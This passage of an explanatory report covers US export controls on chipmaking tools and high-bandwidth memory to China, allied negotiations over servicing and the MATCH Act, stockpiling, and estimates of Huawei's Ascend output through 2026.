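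By then the main dispute had moved to machines already in China. Without constant maintenance, lithography machines and other chipmaking tools soon lose the precision that advanced production demands. Unlike Americans, Dutch and Japanese engineers faced no general restriction on servicing equipment in China's advanced factories.

In April 2024, Estevez was due in the Netherlands with a delegation as Washington pressed the Dutch to end servicing of sensitive machines sold before Dutch controls took effect. *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) links the concern to Huawei's Mate 60 phone of 2023. Some analysts believed that a Chinese factory had used a DUV machine to make the phone's relatively advanced processor. If they were right, a ban on new sales would leave much capacity in place, because machines already installed could keep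 making such chips as long as someone maintained them.

Washington had also asked Japan to widen its controls and was pressing South Korea to restrict tool sales. Freifeld of Reuters reported that Estevez met the Dutch again in June and was then due in Japan. Fortune (2024) reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of tools. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that China might cut off minerals the car industry needed.

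In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the United States had told the Netherlands and Japan it might use the foreign direct product rule to control their chipmaking tools directly if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology.

BIS did extend that rule to foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, but it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. South Korea and Taiwan were not among them. The exemption left Dutch and Japanese officials to license their own companies' tools and to decide whether to close any gaps between their controls and the American ones, including the gap on servicing.

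The Biden administration thought it had closed that gap with the Dutch. Two of its senior officials told Bloomberg that they had reached a handshake agreement with The Hague to limit maintenance in China, but that the Dutch drew back after Donald Trump won the election in November 2024 (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025, *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China*). This account comes only from the American side, and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. It is plausible, though, because a government has little reason to keep an unpopular promise to an administration about to leave office.

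### Chhabra's lessons and the allies' objections

In a September 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Chhabra described what he thinks works in technology diplomacy. Speaking for Anthropic, he said the next restrictions should cover servicing and tool components.

Chhabra put most weight on leadership from the White House. A decision to restrict tools divides an allied government, because its commerce ministry worries about market share and its intelligence services worry about China. He said little can replace coordination from the top, and that "it can be really hard to get things done" unless the allied leader's own office takes part. He named Japan, South Korea, India and Australia among the allies that had been building offices for such coordination.

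His other lesson was that moving first often matters. A presidential decision shows allies that the United States is serious and needs their support. Chhabra said he had found this "pretty consistently over and over again".

The events of 2022 and 2023 fit both lessons. Washington restricted its own companies in October 2022, Biden met both prime ministers in January 2023, and the allies agreed within four months. Long technical consultations and goodwill from joint sanctions on Russia also helped, according to Kilcrease (2025) in *Choking on Export Controls?*. She calls the agreement a political success but notes that Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control. For example, they did not bar their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

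In October 2022, Washington showed commitment by accepting losses for American firms before asking others to do the same. In October 2023 it moved first again, but this time it used the zero threshold to restrict a Dutch firm before the Dutch government had agreed to a restriction. That took a decision away from an ally, which is what Amhaouch complained about.

Coordination between leaders' offices does not reduce what an ally stands to lose. ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. China can also retaliate against the allies. On July 3, 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rule, China announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. The requirement applied to exports to every country, but Chhabra described it as retaliation against American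 allies for the technology controls.

He argued that the Biden administration had limited such reactions by keeping a diplomatic channel to Beijing open and explaining each step and its timing. China responded more mildly in those years than in 2025, when it restricted rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. But the United States was also imposing steep tariffs on China in 2025, so the comparison can't show how much the explanations achieved.

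### Allied alignment in 2025 and 2026

Within weeks of taking office, Trump administration officials met Japanese and Dutch counterparts to discuss keeping Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers from maintaining equipment in China. In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other countries were undermining American controls "by backfilling", and he threatened to act without them (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*).

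A year of talks settled little. American officials said in 2026 that ASML had supported SwaySure Technology, a restricted Chinese firm, according to TechSpot. In April, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned that ASML planned to ship more DUV machines there as soon as that fall.

Congress then took up the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their controls on tools and servicing into line with America's. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their companies. This would in effect put a time limit on the kind of exemption both countries received in 2024. The bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers.

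IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reported that JP Morgan had cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

In June 2026 the Dutch government tried to head off the bill by signing Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative to reduce reliance on China in the supply chains for chips and AI. Darroch reports that the government hoped to persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions. But *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that the dispute over servicing continued while the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to sign.

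In its critique of the bill, CSIS warns that a sudden cutoff could worsen a worldwide memory shortage, because Chinese memory makers depend heavily on ASML equipment. It also points out that BIS has lost experienced staff who negotiated earlier agreements. CSIS goes too far in arguing that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control tools outside the Wassenaar list, since both did so in 2023. But they may be unwilling to do it again, especially under a deadline set by Congress.

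The deeper disagreement is over whether sales keep China dependent on foreign technology. CSIS argues that selling China more preserves leverage, and that restrictions speed up its efforts to replace foreign tools. Chhabra argues that sales can't keep China dependent, because it buys a technology only until it can make it, then pushes out the foreign supplier and competes for the world market. CSIS's own figures offer him some support. Chinese lithography makers meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs, so the US and its allies can still withhold tools that China needs, and since December 2025 Beijing has required chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. ASML may therefore lose much of this market whatever Washington does. That would weaken the case for protecting its sales but would not answer the Dutch objection about sovereignty.

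In late November 2026, while congressional negotiators were trying to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the bill went "way too far". He said that if Congress passed it, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Congress was due to vote in December, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the proposal too broad and said it might be delayed until the new year. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported his comments on December 8, the day before Sjoerdsma was due to begin two days of talks in Washington.

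## December 2024: memory, more tools and foreign-made goods

The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted the processors China could buy and the machines for making them, but barely restricted fast memory. Huawei could still design its own AI processors, the Ascend series, and fit them with memory from South Korea. On December 2, 2024, seven weeks before President Biden left office, BIS restricted that memory. The same package covered more chipmaking tools and more Chinese companies, and extended US law to many tools built abroad.

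### Why an AI processor needs fast memory

A processor can calculate only with data that has reached it. For decades processor speed grew faster than memory speed, and engineers call the resulting limit the "memory wall". It matters most when a trained language model writes text, because the chip has to reread the model's weights (its stored numbers) for each new word or part of a word.

Huawei sells its Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor design but different memory. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, one version reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory and the other reads 4. If a model's weights fill 80 gigabytes, the first version needs 80 ÷ 1,600 = 0.05 seconds to read them once, so it can make at most 20 passes through the model per second. The second needs 0.02 seconds and can make at most 50. A faster processor would not raise either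 limit. Serving many users in one pass divides the reading time among them but does not remove it.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the limit by moving data along thousands of very short paths instead of a few long ones across a circuit board. A manufacturer stacks several memory chips, links them with vertical wires through the silicon, and places the stack right beside the processor. In *Export Controls and HBM*, Wang attributes half the cost of an Nvidia H100 to its HBM.

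Few companies can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States account for 97 percent of production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Samsung had trouble meeting Nvidia's standards for the newest kind and sold to China instead. Those sales made up about a fifth of its HBM revenue in 2024, according to Wang.

### The HBM threshold

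The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines a new measure:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimeters.

A stack needs a license for export to China if its density is above 2, and every HBM stack then in production exceeded that. BIS divided bandwidth by area for much the same reason it had added performance density in 2023. A chip designer could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks.

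A stack of HBM3, the generation of memory in Nvidia's H20, has 1,024 data lines that each carry 6.4 billion bits per second. Together they carry about 6,554 billion bits, or 819 gigabytes, per second. The stack covers roughly 110 square millimeters, so its density is about 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, far above the limit. An early stack of HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, delivers 256 gigabytes per second on about 92 square millimeters, for a density of 2.8.

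HBM2 therefore needs a license too, but it can qualify for an exception for stacks below 3.3. Officials told CSIS that they meant to allow sales of HBM2 under strict checks and block sales of anything newer. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* gives 3.3 as the point where the country-wide control begins, but in the rule it is only the upper limit for the exception.

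The exception comes with conditions meant to keep the memory out of AI processors:

- The exporter must be based in the United States or a listed allied country, without a Chinese parent.
- The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the site that will package it.
- The finished chip must generally stay below the 2023 performance thresholds.
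- A packaging site without a US or allied owner must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the stacks. A gap of more than 1 percent halts further shipments until the exporter resolves it.

BIS presumes it will deny license applications for other sales to Chinese companies. Because Samsung and SK Hynix use American chipmaking tools, the foreign direct product rule applies these limits to them as well as to Micron.

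### Memory already attached to a processor

The memory control does not cover HBM that shares a package with a processor. BIS instead applies its limits on the processor's total processing performance and performance density, reasoning that these already address the danger. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 with HBM3. Huawei could no longer buy HBM3 for a competing chip, so a control aimed at China's AI industry also protected Nvidia's position in China.

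This treatment left a loophole for companies that attached memory to a processor only to export the memory. BIS had partly anticipated this and kept control of HBM attached to a chip that only manages it. Even so, AI Frontiers describes reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors, so that the products looked compliant but buyers in China could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that exposed the practice, believes it has stopped, because the companies' revenues returned to normal.

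### Tools, software and the Entity List

BIS also controlled 24 more types of chipmaking tools and three types of software. The tools include machines for etching, deposition, lithography, inspection and cleaning. Some of them cut the deep, narrow holes for the vertical wires in an HBM stack, so the package restricted both HBM and equipment used to make it. The software includes programs that let older machines produce advanced chips.

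BIS also closed a gap in the 2022 rule, which had treated working memory as advanced if its half-pitch was 18 nanometers or less. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ChangXin Memory, China's largest maker of such memory, had relabeled its 17-nanometer process as 18.5. BIS replaced the half-pitch test with limits on the area of a memory cell and the amount of data stored per square millimeter, neither of which a company can change by renaming its process.

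The 140 additions to the Entity List were mostly Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, along with chip factories and investment companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the package aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI and hold back its efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry.

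One of the new entries was Wuhan Xinxin, known as XMC, which BIS considered likely to become involved in advanced chipmaking. BIS still let suppliers sell it older tools if they gave 45 days' notice and confirmed each year how XMC used them. CSIS calls XMC Huawei's main partner for making HBM and doubts that these reports would stop XMC from converting the tools later.

### A tool from Malaysia and a tool from South Korea

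Two new foreign direct product rules cover chipmaking tools built outside the United States. One applies to the most advanced tools if the seller knows they are going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a longer list of tools for 16 organizations that BIS marked on the Entity List.

Both rules apply to a tool based on the chips inside it. A foreign tool can fall under US law if it contains even one chip made with American equipment. BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip meets this test, since nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment. A matching de minimis rule sets the threshold at zero for tools that contain a US-made chip.

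Patel said American toolmakers had greatly expanded production in Malaysia and Singapore. Suppose one of them builds an advanced etching machine in Malaysia and sells it to a Malaysian distributor, which resells it to a Chinese factory. Before December 2024, the company could argue that the machine had too little American content to need a license. Under the new rule, the sale needs a license because of the chips in the machine's controls.

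If a South Korean company built an advanced deposition machine at home, with a control chip made in Taiwan on American equipment, it would need a US license to sell the machine to China, even if no American firm had designed, built or sold it. The license would be required because South Korea had no equivalent control of its own. A Japanese company would be exempt if it shipped the same kind of machine from Japan, but not if it shipped from Malaysia.

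CSIS points out that the rule's logic covers almost every chipmaking tool, including Chinese ones. Washington could not enforce it inside China, but the rule works on companies in allied countries because they have American business to lose.

### Thirteen million stacks

The rule took effect on December 2, but exporters had until December 31 to comply with the memory controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung sent 7 million HBM stacks to China in that month. It puts China's total stock of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each. If these figures are right, more than half of that stock arrived after the United States announced the ban.

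The buying had begun much earlier. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that HBM controls were likely, and Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August. ChangXin had started ordering equipment for HBM in February, shortly after American commentators suggested such equipment would be the next target.

Tools followed the same pattern over a longer period. Patel said that after the October 2022 controls, China's share of sales at the major toolmakers rose from about 30 percent to a peak of 49 percent at some companies. Gregory Allen of CSIS estimated that Chinese customers had bought three to five years' worth of equipment, and ASML reported that its Chinese customers were struggling to install machines as fast as they arrived.

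Patel and Allen gave these figures to Schneider in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, a ChinaTalk discussion recorded on the day of the announcement. Schneider said he could give the rules a C+ at most. He saw real progress in them but called the delay "deeply harmful" and objected to the concessions to industry.

The month's grace had a commercial reason. Patel explained that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted the older HBM that Samsung was selling to China, so an immediate ban would have left Samsung with stock it could not sell elsewhere. BIS also said that companies needed time to classify their products. But the delay gave Huawei memory for hundreds of thousands of processors, which the rule was written to prevent.

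### Why ChangXin stayed off the list

ChangXin was the company most likely to give China its own HBM, but BIS left it off the Entity List. Allen called the omission "baffling" because the United States was cutting China off from foreign HBM while sparing its leading domestic producer.

AI Frontiers attributes the decision to heavy Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which it says gets 45 percent of its revenue from China. CSIS more cautiously cites an unconfirmed DigiTimes report, based on sources in China's chip supply chain, that the Japanese government argued forcefully against the listing. Japan had an obvious motive, but the public evidence for its role is secondhand.

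American companies had the same motive. ChangXin's capacity had grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and Patel said it was the largest Chinese customer of Applied Materials, an American toolmaker. The new tool controls and the revised definition of advanced memory still applied to ChangXin. But a listing would have covered all its purchases, and suppliers would not have had to judge whether a particular machine would make ordinary memory or HBM.

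### Chhabra on the pace of the controls

Schneider raised the slow rollout with Chhabra in their September 2025 interview. Chhabra agreed that the administration could have done more, faster, saying "of course the answer is yes". He described the pace as the result of a "give-and-take" between industry and national security interests, and said the real danger comes when one of them is not represented. He was proudest of the measures' bipartisan support, which he considered essential in a contest lasting decades.

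His answer helps explain why a major update took about a year. The departments disagreed, as the White House and Commerce had over chip thresholds in 2023, and officials also had to consult companies and allied governments. Allen attributed the length of the new rules, more than 200 pages, to the same negotiations.

It does less to justify the delay between announcement and compliance, because the administration had finished weighing the interests by then. Chhabra was speaking about the controls in general and did not defend that month in particular. The long consultations are also hard to reconcile with his own advice that moving first wins over allies, since Washington negotiated for months in 2024 while Chinese companies read about the plans in the press.

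### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

A more basic objection is that the controls give China a stronger reason to develop its own versions of the technology it can no longer buy. Later that December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that investment in American chipmaking mattered more than export controls. In the official announcement three weeks earlier, she had said that no administration had been tougher in using export controls against China's military modernization. The two statements are compatible if she thought controls could delay China but not secure a lasting American lead.

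Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, made the industry's case against the controls in 2023, warning that they risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". Chinese AI companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's. Their orders pay for Huawei's research, and their engineers find faults in its software. Epoch AI is skeptical that Huawei will catch up, but accepts that this cycle could improve the performance of Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest.

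Chhabra, speaking for a company that competes with Chinese AI developers, gave two replies. The first was that China had already chosen self-reliance. He said the turning point was the first Trump administration's actions against the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, after which Beijing could see that depending on advanced American technology was unwise. He saw "next to no likelihood" of stopping China's drive to make its own.

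This reply concedes part of the objection, because the actions against ZTE and Huawei were also American restrictions. The longer history gives Chhabra a better argument. BIS notes that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, well before those cases. But a government can pursue a long-held goal harder after a shock, and the controls guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers that subsidies alone had not won them.

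His second reply was that critics make the wrong comparison when they cite each Chinese advance as proof that the controls have failed. He said they should ask where China would be if it had unlimited chips as well as its talent and energy supply. He thought the race would then be much tighter.

The right comparison is with what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe. China increased its subsidies while the United States tightened its controls, so their effects are hard to separate. Stockpiles delay the damage by a year or more, and smuggling hides some of it. Without controls, Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia chips, leaving Huawei with fewer customers. China would then have had more computing power but a weaker chip industry, which both sides of the debate could cite as support.

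Patel and colleagues attempted the comparison for one component. In September 2025 they forecast that the HBM shortage would hold Huawei to about 300,000 Ascend 910C processors in 2026. They estimated that the figure would be more than 5 million if there were enough memory for all the advanced processors that Chinese factories could make. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that those factories would make nothing else and that buyers would want every chip. Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks support the general point that memory was a constraint. According to the same analysis, it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines.

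### What China produced in 2026

Huawei did better than that forecast. Epoch AI's median estimate is that it will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The estimate groups the processors by the memory they use.

| Processor | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
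| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the processors use slower memory, a workaround that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei intended these chips for the stage in which a model reads a user's request, which depends less on memory speed than writing the reply does. Another third use foreign HBM, from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Only about one in six uses HBM made in China.

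Huawei's whole output equals about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

Chinese factories have had more success making processors. In late 2024, 7-nanometer output at SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, was only in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, compared with the hundreds of thousands it had once planned. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, enough that memory, not processor manufacturing, would limit Huawei.

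ChangXin is also moving faster than some expected. In December 2024, Wang thought it would need roughly six to eight years to match the best HBM then on sale. In October 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that ChangXin planned to begin producing HBM3E, the kind Nvidia was adopting when Wang wrote. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, and a company with access to foreign supply would have little reason to accept that rate.

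Both sides can cite that result. As industry warned, scarcity has pushed ChangXin into making a product it might otherwise have postponed. But gaps in the controls also helped. ChangXin has relied partly on American, Japanese and Dutch machines that it bought before the controls or was able to buy because it was never on the Entity List.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as ChangXin expands, but not quickly enough for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

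How much that delay matters depends on when AI's most important advances arrive. Chhabra argued in September 2025 that the controls need to work only for a limited time, because he expected "transformative capabilities" within three years. On that timetable, China's chip industry will still be far behind when those capabilities arrive. If the advances take until the 2030s, the growth of a Chinese industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers will matter much more.
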